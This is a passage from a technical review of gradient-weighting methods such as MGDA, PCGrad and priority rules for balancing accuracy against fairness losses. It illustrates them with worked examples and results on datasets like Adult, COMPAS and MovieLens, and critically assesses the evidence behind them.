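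Liu and Vicente also trained on samples with equal numbers of men and women, and the conflict between the losses was just as strong, so the shortage of women in the data did not cause it. A lower squared covariance went with a smaller gap in positive rates, as Lohaus and colleagues' experiments suggest it would for such a simple model.

For race, which has five categories in Adult, they computed one squared covariance per category and minimized a smooth approximation of the largest. They also trained with a utility loss, a gender fairness loss and a race fairness loss at once. The two fairness losses did not conflict on this dataset.

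Their rival method was the constrained training of Zafar and colleagues. It minimizes the utility loss while keeping the covariance below a limit ε, and it produces a front by repeating this for many values of ε. Liu and Vicente compared the two methods on 40 training sets:

| Measure | Meaning | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Purity | Share of a method's models that no model from either method dominates | ε-constraint, slightly |
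| Spread | How small and even the gaps along the front are | PF-SMG |
| Hypervolume | Area of loss pairs that the models dominate, up to a reference point | PF-SMG |
| Cost | Computing time and gradient evaluations per nondominated model | PF-SMG |

The constrained method's models were thus slightly closer to the true front, while PF-SMG covered more of it with less computation. Some of the constrained method's extra computation was probably wasted, because 70 to 80% of its solutions turned out to be dominated. Twenty of the 40 training sets are synthetic samples from one distribution and the other twenty are random samples of Adult, so the comparison is weak evidence about other kinds of data. It also doesn't include training with a fixed-weight sum.

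### False negatives on COMPAS

The second dataset concerns COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica published defendants' records, including whether each defendant reoffended within two years. Liu and Vicente used the records of 5,278 Black and white defendants and aimed for equal opportunity.

They treated not reoffending as the positive outcome because it is the favorable one. A false negative is therefore a person who the model predicted would reoffend but who did not. If reoffending were the positive outcome, the same mistake would be a false positive.

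The most accurate model had a false-negative rate of 0.35 for Black defendants and 0.175 for white defendants. The model whose fairness loss was zero had rates of 0.28 and 0.23. Among the 1,514 Black and 1,281 white defendants in the dataset who did not reoffend, the second model misclassified about 106 fewer Black defendants and about 70 more white defendants. The gap between the two groups' rates narrowed from 17.5 percentage points to 5, partly because the rate for white defendants rose.

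Liu and Vicente suggest that the remaining 5 points come from having too few records for the covariance to be a good approximation. Their formula may also contribute, though they do not discuss this. It replaces the score s with min(0, s) for people who did not reoffend and with zero for those who did, and then takes the squared covariance with race. This covariance is zero when the two groups have the same average value, but each average includes the reoffenders, who all count as zero. Among the Black defendants, 47.7% did not reoffend, compared with 60.9% of the white defendants. The two averages are therefore equal when the average shortfall below zero is 60.9/47.7, or 1.28, times as large among Black non-reoffenders as among white ones. The false-negative rates that Liu and Vicente found, 0.28 and 0.23, have a ratio of 1.22. Computing the covariance among non-reoffenders only would remove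 this distortion.

This fairness loss is not convex. PF-SMG produced reasonable trade-offs with it, but the constrained method did not. Because the dataset is small, Liu and Vicente trained and tested on the same records, so the error rates for new defendants could differ.

### Why the scale of a loss matters

MGDA depends on the units of the losses, which can slow training badly. Milojković, Antognini and colleagues warn in *Multi-Gradient Descent for Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* (2020) that when the gradients differ greatly in length, one objective dominates training. In MGDA, this is usually the objective with the shorter gradient.

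In the running example, g_u = (4, 0) and g_f = (−1, 1). MGDA gives utility a weight of 3/13, and a step of size η lowers both losses by 0.615η. Now divide the fairness loss by ten, as if the programmer had chosen a different unit. Its gradient becomes (−0.1, 0.1), and the formula for two gradients gives

w = 0.42/16.82 ≈ 0.025.

The shortest weighted average is about (0.002, 0.098), and both losses now fall by 0.0095η, about 1/65 as much as before. One unit of the rescaled fairness loss equals ten units of the original, so the original fairness loss falls by 0.095η, ten times as much as the utility loss. A larger learning rate can make up for the shorter step but not for this imbalance.

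The effect grows quickly as the fairness gradient shrinks. If its length is s times the original, the common rate is

R = 16s² / ((4 + s)² + s²),

which is close to s² when s is small. Dividing the fairness loss by 100 instead of 10 would slow utility training by almost another factor of 100.

Milojković and colleagues saw something similar when they trained recommender systems for relevance and revenue. Their revenue loss was the relevance loss with each item's error multiplied by its price. Without a correction for scale, MGDA did about as well as training for relevance alone. Most prices are presumably above one, which would make the revenue gradient longer than the relevance gradient, so MGDA would give it little weight.

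### Dividing by the initial loss

Milojković and colleagues correct for scale by dividing each gradient by the value of its loss at the start of training. That value is a constant, so the method is MGDA applied to two rescaled losses that each start at 1, and the proof of common descent applies without changes. Multiplying a loss by ten also multiplies its initial value by ten, so the rescaled gradient does not depend on the loss's units.

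Suppose the utility loss starts at 0.60 and the fairness loss at 0.05, with the gradients from the running example. The normalized gradients are (6.67, 0) and (−20, 20). The utility weight is now 0.84 and the update vector is (2.4, 3.2). A step of size η lowers the utility loss by 9.6η and the fairness loss by 0.8η, so each loss falls by 16η times its starting value. The two relative decreases are equal whenever the gradients conflict.

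In experiments on films and books, MGDA with this normalization gave the best balance of relevance and revenue. Normalization also greatly improved the results of a fixed-weight sum, so its benefit is not limited to MGDA.

Milojković and colleagues treat the initial loss as a rough maximum, which is risky for a fairness loss. An untrained model often gives everyone similar scores, so its fairness loss starts close to zero. Dividing by this small number makes the fairness gradient very large later in training, so MGDA puts almost all the weight on utility. If the initial fairness loss is exactly zero, the division is impossible.

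### The tanh loss and a guard against useless models

Padh and colleagues adopted initial-loss normalization and combined it with a closer stand-in for demographic parity. They replace each approval decision with

tanh(3 max(0, s)),

where s is the applicant's score. The value is 0 for every rejected applicant, 0.29 for a score of 0.1, 0.91 for a score of 0.5 and 0.995 for a score of 1. The fairness loss is the difference between the two groups' averages. Padh and colleagues write it as a signed difference, but minimizing that would reward favoritism towards one group. They describe zero as perfect fairness, so the loss presumably uses the absolute value.

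For the eight applicants in the earlier table, the covariance was zero although the lender approved 75% of group 1 and 25% of group 0. The tanh averages are 0.746 for group 1 and 0.250 for group 0, and their difference of 0.496 almost equals the true gap of 0.5.

The fairness gradient is less satisfactory because only people whom the model barely approves have much influence on it. The curve has a slope of 3 just above the threshold, about 0.03 at a score of 1, and zero for every rejected applicant, so the gradient vanishes if the model rejects everyone. Padh and colleagues chose the number 3 as a compromise, based on experiments.

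To guard against constant predictions, they add a tenth of the cross-entropy to the fairness loss, so training no longer gets stuck at zero feature weights. In the four-applicant example, the utility loss started at 0.693 with a gradient of (0, −0.5, 0). Adding a tenth of it to the squared covariance gives a second loss that starts at 0.0693 with a gradient of (0, −0.05, 0). After division by the initial losses, the two gradients are identical, so MGDA trains for accuracy at full speed. The extra term also keeps the initial fairness loss well away from zero, so it is safe to divide by it.

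This weakens the fairness guarantee. Common descent now applies to the sum of the fairness term and a tenth of the cross-entropy, so the fairness term alone can rise, as long as it rises by less than a tenth of the fall in cross-entropy.

### Results on four datasets

Padh and colleagues tested a network with two hidden layers on Adult, COMPAS, a Dutch census and CelebA. On the census the task was to predict whether a person has a high-income occupation. On CelebA it was to predict from a photograph's other labels whether the person is smiling. Each cell gives the gap in positive rates, followed by the error rate:

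| Dataset | No fairness loss | Padh and colleagues | Lohaus and colleagues | Constant prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.19, 17% | 0.09, 18% | 0.00, 24% | 0.00, 24% |
| COMPAS | 0.20, 32% | 0.04, 32% | 0.03, 45% | 0.00, 46% |
| Dutch census | 0.16, 18% | 0.08, 19% | 0.02, 23% | 0.00, 48% |
| CelebA | 0.20, 15% | 0.06, 16% | 0.01, 17% | 0.00, 48% |

The method at least halved the gap on every dataset and added at most one point of error. Lohaus and colleagues' method, which searches for the right strength of a fairness penalty, nearly closed the gap, but on Adult and COMPAS its models were hardly better than a constant prediction. The choice is less clear on CelebA, where the gap fell from 0.06 to 0.01 with one more point of error.

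The pattern was similar for equal opportunity, except on the Dutch census, where Lohaus and colleagues' method had the smaller gap in true-positive rates (0.01 against 0.03) at the same 18% error.

These results do not isolate the effect of dynamic weighting. Padh and colleagues copied the results for the competing methods from Lohaus and colleagues' paper, so the methods differ in the type of model as well as in how they handle fairness. The two-loss tests also lack the most informative comparison, the same network and tanh loss with fixed weights.

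Padh and colleagues compared their method with a plain sum of three losses: utility, fairness by race and fairness by gender. On COMPAS, the hypervolume was 0.61 for their method and 0.55 for the plain sum. On Adult, it was 0.60 for their method, 0.30 for the plain sum and 0.31 for training with no fairness loss. The plain sum did no better on Adult than ignoring fairness, which suggests that its weights were badly chosen. Padh and colleagues do not report trying other weights.

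### Fairness to users and producers

Recommender systems raise a different fairness problem because they serve both users, who want good suggestions, and the producers of films or music, who want people to see their work. *A Multi-objective Optimization Framework for Multi-stakeholder Fairness-aware Recommendation* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) applied MGDA to both sides with a method called Multi-FR.

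Wu and colleagues define four fairness losses. Two compare the quality of recommendations for different groups of users, by gender and by age. The other two compare the exposure of each group of items, by genre or by popularity, with a target based on how many users the items suit. Exposure is high for items near the top of a list and falls off further down. An item's rank changes in jumps, like a loan approval, so they replace it with a smooth approximation. At each step, MGDA computes the weights on the accuracy loss and whichever fairness losses are in use. Gradient normalization is optional.

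On a MovieLens dataset with 943 users, they added Multi-FR to a standard recommender and measured its top ten suggestions:

| Measure | Standard recommender | With Multi-FR | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (share of relevant films found) | 0.2152 | 0.2055 | −4.5% |
| Disparity between men and women | 1.3580 | 0.9877 | −27.3% |
| Disparity in exposure between genres | 1.2131 | 0.8235 | −32.1% |

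The results were similar with two other recommenders and two larger datasets. With the most accurate recommender, recall over the top 20 suggestions fell by 1.7% to 4.2%. The loss was sometimes greater, as on music data from Last.fm, where a measure that rewards placing relevant items near the top fell by 8.8% with the standard recommender.

Wu and colleagues also compared Multi-FR with three earlier fairness methods, and Multi-FR generally had the lowest disparities. However, Multi-FR is trained to minimize these same disparity measures, while the earlier methods use other definitions of fairness. Multi-FR also did better than the earlier methods on several general measures, such as how evenly exposure is spread over individual items.

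Their test against fixed weights favors Multi-FR in another way. They trained with one accuracy loss and one fairness loss, and tried a range of fixed weights. They plotted the average of five runs for each fixed weight, but for Multi-FR they plotted the best of five, the run whose largest loss was smallest. Some of the visible advantage could therefore come from selection. This selection rule also depends on how the losses are scaled, because multiplying one loss by ten can change which loss is the largest.

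Like Sener and Koltun, Wu and colleagues describe the resulting models as Pareto optimal, although the theory that they cite covers only Pareto stationarity.

### Dividing by the current loss

A newer rule for handling scale comes from the training of language models. In *MGDA-DECOUPLED*, Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026) balance alignment goals such as helpfulness and honesty. They frame this as fairness in the sense that training should not neglect the harder goals. None of their objectives compares demographic groups.

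Unlike initial-loss normalization, MGDA-Decoupled divides each gradient by the current value of its loss and uses the divided gradients only to compute the weights. It then applies those weights to the original gradients.

The first change helps with the trap. Vári-Kakas and colleagues constructed a two-parameter problem in which one loss is zero everywhere on a circle, and only one point on the circle minimizes both losses. Plain MGDA stalled when it reached the circle, because that loss has zero gradient there. MGDA-Decoupled came within 0.01 of the common minimum in 265 steps, while using equal fixed weights took 1,201.

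The squared covariance behaves the same way. Dividing its gradient, 2C∇C, by the loss, C², gives 2∇C/C, which grows without limit as C shrinks. The weight therefore moves to utility when the model is nearly fair. In the four-applicant example that started with θ₁ = 0.002, plain MGDA raised θ₂ by about 0.000002 in its first step, whereas MGDA-Decoupled puts all the weight on utility and raises θ₂ by 1 with the same step size. If C is zero, the ratio is 0/0 and the program needs another rule.

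The second change breaks the guarantee of common descent. Take the running example with current losses of 0.60 and 0.05, which are also the initial losses at the first step:

| Rule | Utility weight | Update vector | Change in utility loss | Change in fairness loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MGDA | 0.23 | (0.15, 0.77) | −0.62η | −0.62η |
| Initial-loss normalization | 0.84 | (2.4, 3.2) | −9.6η | −0.8η |
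| MGDA-Decoupled | 0.84 | (3.2, 0.16) | −12.8η | +3.04η |

The last two rules compute the same weights. The weight of 0.84 on utility suits the normalized gradients, where the fairness gradient is much longer. When the same weight is applied to the original gradients, utility dominates and the fairness loss rises. For the original gradients in this example, only utility weights between 1/5 and 1/3 lower both losses. MGDA-Decoupled stays in that range only if the utility loss is between about 0.85 and 1.56 times the fairness loss. Vári-Kakas and colleagues describe their rule as finding a shared descent direction, which is true when the losses are nearly equal or the gradients do not conflict, but not in general.

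The guarantee would hold again if the program also applied the weights to the divided gradients. A gradient divided by its current loss is the gradient of the loss's logarithm, so the method would be MGDA on the two logarithms. Lowering the logarithm of a positive loss also lowers the loss.

MGDA-Decoupled also may not stop at a Pareto-stationary point. Suppose the gradients are (4, 0) and (−1, 0), which cancel with weights of 1/5 and 4/5, and the losses are again 0.60 and 0.05. The rule gives weights of 3/4 and 1/4, so the update vector is (2.75, 0). A step against it lowers the larger loss and raises the smaller one. The update vanishes at such a point only if the two losses are equal. Equal losses may be a sensible target for several goals that share one type of loss, and Vári-Kakas and colleagues credit much of their method's success to this similarity. But whether a cross-entropy and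 a covariance are equal depends on the choice of units.

They tested MGDA-Decoupled on two small language models with four goals: following instructions, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. GPT-4o compared the models' answers with high-quality reference answers. On the larger model, Google's Gemma 2 with 2.6 billion parameters, MGDA-Decoupled raised the overall rate of wins minus losses by 2.3 percentage points over the starting model, and no other method had a statistically significant gain. It beat equal fixed weights by 0.3 to 0.7 points on each of the four goals, but the significance tests compared each method only with the starting model.

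## 2020 to 2025: removing the conflict, or putting utility first

MGDA gives the fairness loss most of the weight when its gradient is small, and stops when that gradient is zero. Two other kinds of rule avoid both problems. PCGrad, introduced by Yu and colleagues in 2020, removes the part of each gradient that conflicts with the other and adds the results. Priority rules, introduced in 2021, set how fast the utility loss must fall and use any remaining freedom to improve fairness.

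### Subtracting the conflict

PCGrad is short for "projecting conflicting gradients". The program first computes the inner product of the two gradients. If it is zero or positive, the program simply adds them. If it is negative, the program removes from each gradient its component along the other:

g_u′ = g_u − (g_u · g_f / ‖g_f‖²) g_f

g_f′ = g_f − (g_u · g_f / ‖g_u‖²) g_u

The update vector is g_u′ + g_f′. In the running example, g_u = (4, 0), g_f = (−1, 1) and their inner product is −4. The projected utility gradient is (4, 0) + 2(−1, 1) = (2, 2), which is perpendicular to g_f. The projected fairness gradient is (−1, 1) + ¼(4, 0) = (0, 1), which is perpendicular to g_u. Their sum is (2, 3), and a step of size η against it lowers the utility loss by 8η and the fairness loss by η.

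Both losses fall because each projected gradient affects only its own loss, to first order. When the gradients conflict, the utility loss falls at the rate s‖g_u‖² and the fairness loss at the rate s‖g_f‖², where s is 1 minus the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients (1/2 in the example). With two losses, PCGrad therefore finds a common descent direction unless one gradient is zero or the two point in exactly opposite directions.

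MGDA lowers two conflicting losses at the same rate, whereas PCGrad lowers them in proportion to the squared lengths of their gradients. If the programmer divides the fairness loss by ten, MGDA's progress on utility drops by a factor of 65. PCGrad still lowers the utility loss at a rate of 8, but it lowers the fairness loss, measured in its original units, at a rate of only 0.1.

PCGrad also avoids getting stuck where the feature weights are zero. The fairness gradient is zero there, so it doesn't conflict with the utility gradient, and PCGrad follows the full utility gradient.

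### Where PCGrad comes to rest

PCGrad's convergence proof follows the sum of the two losses, F = f_u + f_f. Suppose F is L-smooth and the gradients conflict. To first order, a step of size η lowers F by ηs(‖g_u‖² + ‖g_f‖²). The squared length of the update vector works out as s‖g_u − g_f‖². Putting both into the smoothness inequality, with η at most 1/L, shows that F falls by at least

(η/2) s ‖g_u + g_f‖².

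This is positive unless the gradients cancel or point in exactly opposite directions. Yu and colleagues conclude from this that, for two convex losses, PCGrad either reaches the minimum of F or ends at a point where the gradients are exactly opposed.

With gradients of (4, 0) and (−1, 0), for instance, both projections are zero and PCGrad stops, although using the plain sum, (3, 0), would keep lowering F. How much higher F ends up depends on the starting point. In the earlier example, where the two losses are half the squared distances to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), PCGrad never moves from (0.8, 0) and F stays at 1.64, whereas training on the plain sum lowers it to 1.

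Both possible end points are Pareto stationary, and *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) restates the theorem in those terms. It also points out that PCGrad, unlike MGDA, has no clear objective at each step, which makes a general convergence guarantee hard to prove.

Yu and colleagues expect the two gradients to rarely be exactly opposed in practice, because mini-batch gradients are noisy. Nearly opposed gradients could still slow training. The paper's convergence bound for nonconvex losses shrinks like 1/T after T steps, but it contains the factor 1/sin²θ, where θ is the angle between the gradients at the step where they are most opposed. That factor is 2 at 135 degrees and about 130 at 175 degrees.

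The factor disappears if one measures progress by R instead of by the gradient of F. When the gradients conflict, R equals s‖g_u‖²‖g_f‖²/‖g_u − g_f‖², which is at most a quarter of s(‖g_u‖² + ‖g_f‖²). With a step size of 1/(2L), the smoothness inequality then shows that F falls by at least R/L at every step, whether or not the gradients conflict. Adding up T steps gives

smallest R in T steps ≤ L(F(x₀) − inf F)/T.

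So for two losses, PCGrad approaches Pareto stationarity at the same 1/T rate as MGDA, even if the losses are nonconvex. A wide angle between the two gradients slows the descent of F, but also means the model is already close to Pareto stationary.

Yu and colleagues' second theorem gives conditions under which one PCGrad step leaves F lower than one step on the plain sum. The gradients must conflict strongly and differ greatly in length, the curvature must be high, and the step size must be at least 2/ℓ, where ℓ is their lower bound on the curvature along the step. By an inequality in their proof, a plain step of that size does not lower F at all, so the theorem applies only to learning rates that are too high for ordinary gradient descent. For small steps, the plain sum lowers F faster, by 10η against 9η in the running example. Only experiments can settle whether PCGrad beats well-chosen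 fixed weights in real training.

### Three losses in two hospital datasets

With more than two losses, the program takes each gradient in turn and projects it against the others in random order. A later projection can bring back a conflict that an earlier one removed. Suppose the gradients for utility, fairness by race and fairness by sex are

(1, 0, 0), (−1, 2, 0) and (−1, −1, 1).

A step against (1, 1, 3) would lower all three losses at the same rate. But suppose the program projects each fairness gradient first against the utility gradient and then against the other fairness gradient. The fairness gradients become (−0.67, 1.33, 0.67) and (−0.4, −0.2, 1). The utility gradient becomes (0.4, 0, 0.4) or (0.4, 0.2, 0.33), depending on which fairness gradient it is projected against first. Either way, the first entry of the sum of the three projected gradients is −0.67, so the step raises the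 utility loss by 0.67η.

Wang and Yang (2025), in *Balancing Fairness and Performance in Healthcare AI*, applied PCGrad's rule to these same three kinds of loss and called the method FairGrad. They trained logistic regression to predict whether patients would complete treatment for substance use, using records of 10,673 patients, and whether patients with sepsis would die in hospital, using records of 9,349 patients.

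Each fairness loss is half the sum of the squared gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates. Wang and Yang define these rates using the model's yes-or-no predictions, which have no useful gradient, and they do not specify the smooth approximation that training would need.

The table gives averages over five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Each gap is the average of the absolute differences in true-positive and false-positive rates.

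| Method | Treatment: AUC | Race gap | Sex gap | Sepsis: AUC | Race gap | Sex gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness loss | 0.864 | 0.051 | 0.057 | 0.743 | 0.075 | 0.035 |
| Adversarial training | 0.862 | 0.040 | 0.046 | 0.739 | 0.049 | 0.040 |
| Constrained training | 0.827 | 0.026 | 0.032 | 0.715 | 0.025 | 0.028 |
| PCGrad's rule | 0.861 | 0.037 | 0.043 | 0.732 | 0.039 | 0.033 |

PCGrad's rule cut the race gap by 29% on the treatment data and 48% on the sepsis data, and lowered AUC by at most 0.01. Constrained training narrowed the gaps further but lost about ten times as much AUC on treatment and three times as much on sepsis. Wang and Yang prefer their method because it has the highest combined score. The reported scores match the harmonic mean of AUC and 1 minus each of the two gaps. Their method only narrowly beats adversarial training, scoring 0.925 against 0.923 on treatment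 and 0.872 against 0.870 on sepsis.

These differences may be smaller than the noise. The treatment data contain only 183 non-white patients in the positive class, or about 37 per test fold. Changing the prediction for one of these patients moves that fold's race gap by about 0.014, almost the same as the average improvement of 0.015. Wang and Yang call the fairness gains statistically significant in their abstract, but their tables include no significance tests or measures of variation between folds. They ran the competing methods with default settings and did not try a fixed-weight sum of the same three losses.

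### Fairness conflicts between tasks

Roy, Koutlis and colleagues (2023), in *FairBranch*, used the same projection for a different conflict. When a network performs several tasks, making one task fairer can make another less fair, which they call bias transfer. If each task has a utility loss and a fairness loss, T tasks have T(2T − 1) pairs of losses that could conflict, or 1,891 pairs for 31 tasks.

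FairBranch reduces gradient conflict by splitting the network. Training starts with layers that all tasks share. FairBranch then works down from the top layer, grouping tasks whose parameters have become similar and giving each group its own copy of the layer. Within these branches, it projects the fairness gradients of different tasks against each other.

When utility and fairness conflict within one task, FairBranch gives utility absolute priority by simply setting the weight on the fairness loss to zero. In the running example, the update would be (4, 0), which lowers the utility loss by 16η and raises the fairness loss by 4η. This may be less harmful than it sounds because of how Roy and colleagues define the fairness loss. For each label, it is the cross-entropy of whichever group the model predicts worse, so it often falls together with the utility loss.

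The tests of FairBranch used US census data, with gender as the protected attribute, and the CelebA photographs. The table compares each multi-task network with separate networks for each task. Each cell gives the average change in accuracy, then the average change in violation of equalized odds, both in percentage points.

| Method | Census, 2018 to 2019 | Census, 2019 to 2021 | CelebA, gender, 17 tasks | CelebA, age, 31 tasks |
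|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBranch | +3.6, 0.0 | +3.2, 0.0 | +3.6, −0.3 | +0.6, 0.0 |
| PCGrad | +1.5, +0.6 | +2.5, +0.6 | +3.5, +0.8 | +2.5, +0.4 |
| L2TFMT, an earlier fair method | +2.4, +0.2 | −0.5, +0.3 | −2.2, +0.1 | −2.0, +0.3 |

FairBranch was the only one of the seven methods tested that never increased average unfairness. This is weak evidence for projecting fairness gradients, because Roy and colleagues ran PCGrad without a fairness loss. FairBranch differs from it in having fairness losses, branches and a projection between fairness gradients, and they did not test a version without the projection to show how much it contributes. Conflicts between fairness gradients also remained common late in training, after most conflicts between utility gradients had faded.

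### A minimum rate for utility

A lender may want more control than FairBranch's all-or-nothing rule gives. Gong, Liu and Liu (2021) propose dynamic barrier gradient descent, which sets an adjustable minimum φ on the rate at which the main loss falls. Their paper, *Automatic and Harmless Regularization with Constrained and Lexicographic Optimization*, is also titled *Bi-objective Trade-off with Dynamic Barrier Gradient Descent*.

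With utility as the main loss, the rule looks at all update vectors d for which g_u · d is at least φ, and picks the one closest to the fairness gradient. The solution is

d = g_f + λg_u, where λ = max(0, (φ − g_u · g_f)/‖g_u‖²).

This λ is the smallest non-negative weight on utility that meets the minimum. If the fairness gradient already lowers the utility loss fast enough, λ is zero and the program follows fairness alone. In the running example, the squared length of g_u is 16, so λ is (φ + 4)/16:

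| φ | λ | Update vector | Change in utility loss | Change in fairness loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | (0, 1) | 0 | −η |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | (0.15, 1) | −0.6η | −0.85η |
| 8 | 0.75 | (2, 1) | −8η | +η |
| 16 | 1.25 | (4, 1) | −16η | +3η |

In this example, both losses fall only if φ is between 0 and 4. A higher minimum φ lowers the utility loss faster but is worse for fairness. PCGrad's vector, (2, 3), also lowers the utility loss at a rate of 8, but it lowers the fairness loss too. The priority rule gives (2, 1) because the rule stays as close as possible to the original fairness gradient and does not require fairness to improve.

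Gong and colleagues suggest two ways to set φ. To give utility strict priority, they set φ to the squared length of g_u, which is 16 here, so the utility loss falls at least as fast as in ordinary training. To allow a tolerance c on the utility loss, they set φ to f_u − c. This is positive while the loss is above c and negative once it is below c, where the utility loss may rise to improve fairness. Their default φ is the smaller of the squared length of g_u and the gap between the utility loss and a lower bound. With a utility loss of 0.60 and a lower bound of zero, φ is 0.60, and both losses fall.

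### What utility first converges to

With a tolerance c, the utility loss falls to c and never rises above it again. From then on, the fairness loss never rises. If λ stays bounded while the utility loss is above c, a measure of the remaining error shrinks like 1/t with training time t. At a point where the update is zero, g_f + λg_u = 0. Dividing by 1 + λ shows that a weighted average of the gradients is zero, so the point is Pareto stationary. The proof requires the utility gradient to stay bounded away from zero while the utility loss is above c, since otherwise the program could get stuck in a poor local minimum.

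Under strict priority, the utility gradient g_u shrinks towards zero and λ grows without limit. When φ is the squared length of g_u, the smallest value of φ over the first t steps shrinks like 1/t, and the smallest squared length of the update vector shrinks like 1/√t.

A model with zero utility gradient is Pareto stationary however unfair it is, so Gong and colleagues derive a stronger condition for the limit. Under further assumptions, moving from the limit to nearby models that also have zero utility gradient cannot lower the fairness loss to first order. The rule is meant to find the fairest of the equally accurate models nearby.

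How much fairness this yields depends on how many models reach the lowest utility loss. Logistic regression usually has only one, so strict priority leads to the same model as ordinary training, and the fairness loss changes only the path the parameters take to get there. A lender using such a simple model needs to accept a utility loss above the minimum to get a fairer one. A large neural network can have many models with the lowest utility loss, which leaves room to choose a fairer one.

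All of these results assume that training takes infinitely small steps and uses exact gradients. Gong and colleagues list both assumptions as limitations of their analysis.

They also give an example in which knowing the right fixed weight would not help. It has one parameter x between 0 and 1, losses of √(1 − x) and √x, and a limit of √0.5 on the second loss. The best allowed value is x = 0.5, where the two gradients cancel with equal weights. But the equally weighted sum of the losses is at its maximum there (1.41, compared with 1 at either end), so gradient descent on that sum moves x away from 0.5. The priority rule with tolerance √0.5 moves x towards 0.5 from both sides.

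To test this on fairness, Gong and colleagues trained on 5,000 records from the Adult dataset, using the squared covariance between gender and the model's predictions as the fairness loss. They repeated the training with different tolerances to get a range of trade-offs, which they compared with fixed-weight training at 20 evenly spaced weights. The priority rule found a better set of trade-offs, with a concave front, while fixed weights ended in a different and worse region of parameter space. The two methods reached different local minima, so the shape of the front does not explain the whole difference, and the starting point and path of training may matter as much.

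### Fairness without group labels

Lenders and hospitals often lack data on race or may not use it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior*, adapted the priority rule for this case. Their method, VFair, aims for similar prediction losses in every group, which is different from demographic parity and equalized odds. If every individual had the same loss, every possible group would have the same average loss. VFair therefore takes the mean of the individual losses, μ, as its utility loss and their standard deviation, σ, as its fairness loss. The update vector is ∇σ + λ∇μ, with

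λ = max(1 − ∇μ · ∇σ/‖∇μ‖², μ/σ).

The first expression in the brackets is Gong and colleagues' formula with strict priority. The second prevents any individual's weight from becoming negative, because a negative weight would train the model to make worse predictions for that person.

When the second expression is larger, the weight on each individual is that person's loss divided by σ. If three applicants each have a loss of 0.2 and a fourth has a loss of 1, the fourth gets five times the weight of each of the others. Apart from the step size, the method then reduces to gradient descent on a single fixed objective, the average squared loss.

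Wang and colleagues prove that the gap in average loss between any two groups is at most a constant times σ. The constant grows with the square of the number of people and is about 700,000 for 1,000 people, so the bound is useless at that size. Comparing variances gives a much tighter bound. If a group makes up a share p of the population, the squared gap between its average loss and everyone else's, multiplied by p(1 − p), is part of the overall variance σ². The gap is therefore at most σ/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2σ for half the population and 3.3σ for a tenth. This bound loosens as the group gets smaller, so a small σ protects very small groups poorly.

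The VFair paper gives no convergence theorem for its method and refers to the one for the priority rule. That proof assumes exact gradients, whereas VFair trains on mini-batches with a running average of the mean loss.

The experiments compare VFair with ordinary training over ten runs. Each table cell gives the value for ordinary training and then for VFair, both multiplied by 100. The first two datasets have yes-or-no outcomes, which the model predicts as a number between 0 and 1.

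| Dataset | Mean squared error | Largest gap between groups | Variance of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school | 12.88, 12.95 | 7.33, 6.63 | 4.89, 3.66 |
| COMPAS | 23.08, 23.15 | 2.50, 0.93 | 3.23, 0.47 |
| Communities and Crime | 41.15, 41.17 | 106.56, 104.54 | 87.52, 67.44 |
| AgeDB, ages in photographs | 4.25, 3.57 | 0.15, 0.12 | 0.57, 0.23 |

VFair reduced the variance significantly on all four datasets without a significant loss of accuracy. On every dataset, the gaps between groups shrank by a smaller percentage than the variance did. The largest reduction in the gap was 63%, on COMPAS, but that result calls for some caution because the very low variance under VFair suggests that many of its predictions moved close to 0.5. Predicting 0.5 for every defendant gives no gap at all and a mean squared error of 25 on this scale, only slightly worse than the 23.08 from ordinary training.

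Classification was less successful. On Adult, law school and COMPAS, the largest gap in accuracy between groups fell by about 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Wang and colleagues attribute this to accuracy depending only on which side of the threshold a prediction falls, so evening out the losses can move many predictions without changing any decisions. Lohaus and colleagues found the same weakness in the covariance.

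Wang and colleagues also tested each part of λ separately. In classification, μ/σ alone gave competitive results. Without it, training on the law school and COMPAS datasets sometimes collapsed into a model that puts everyone near the decision threshold. VFair's benefit may therefore come more from giving extra weight to people with high losses than from resolving conflicts between gradients.

### Fairness between tasks

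*Fair Resource Allocation in Multi-Task Learning* (Ban and Ji, 2024) uses "fair" to describe how evenly an update divides progress among several losses, not fairness between groups of people. Ban and Ji borrow the idea from communication networks, which must share limited capacity among users.

If an update vector d lowers loss i at the rate xᵢ = gᵢ · d, their rule chooses d to maximize the sum of xᵢ^(1−α)/(1 − α) over all the losses, with a limit on the length of d. A higher α gives more importance to whichever loss is falling slowest. The solution is a weighted sum of the gradients in which the weight on each loss is xᵢ^(−α). The rates depend on the weights and the weights on the rates, so the program solves for both together. Although Ban and Ji do not test a fairness loss, the rule also works for the two gradients in the running example:

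| α | Update vector | Change in utility loss | Change in fairness loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, the plain sum | (3, 1) | −12η | +2η |
| 1 | (0.54, 1.31) | −2.16η | −0.77η |
| 2 | (0.39, 1.27) | −1.55η | −0.89η |
| Infinity, the direction of MGDA | (0.25, 1.25) | −η | −η |

Setting α = 1 is useful for fairness losses because the update then does not depend on the scale of the loss. Multiplying a loss by ten makes its gradient ten times as long and its weight a tenth as large, so the two changes cancel.

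Ban and Ji prove that some subsequence of the models converges to a Pareto-stationary point, but give no convergence rate. They assume that the gradients are linearly independent at every model that is not Pareto stationary. For two losses, this means neither gradient is a multiple of the other. They show that the gradients become linearly dependent in the limit, so under this assumption the limit must be Pareto stationary.

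The assumption fails whenever the two gradients point the same way. The gradients (4, 0) and (1, 0) are linearly dependent, but a step against either lowers both losses, and R is 1. This can happen in fairness training. In the four-applicant example, adding a tenth of the cross-entropy to the squared covariance, as Padh and colleagues' guard does, makes the two gradients parallel at zero feature weights. The rule still lowers both losses there, but the theorem no longer applies.

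Without the added cross-entropy, the fairness gradient at that point is zero, so no update vector gives fairness a positive rate, and the rule's equation for the weights has no solution.

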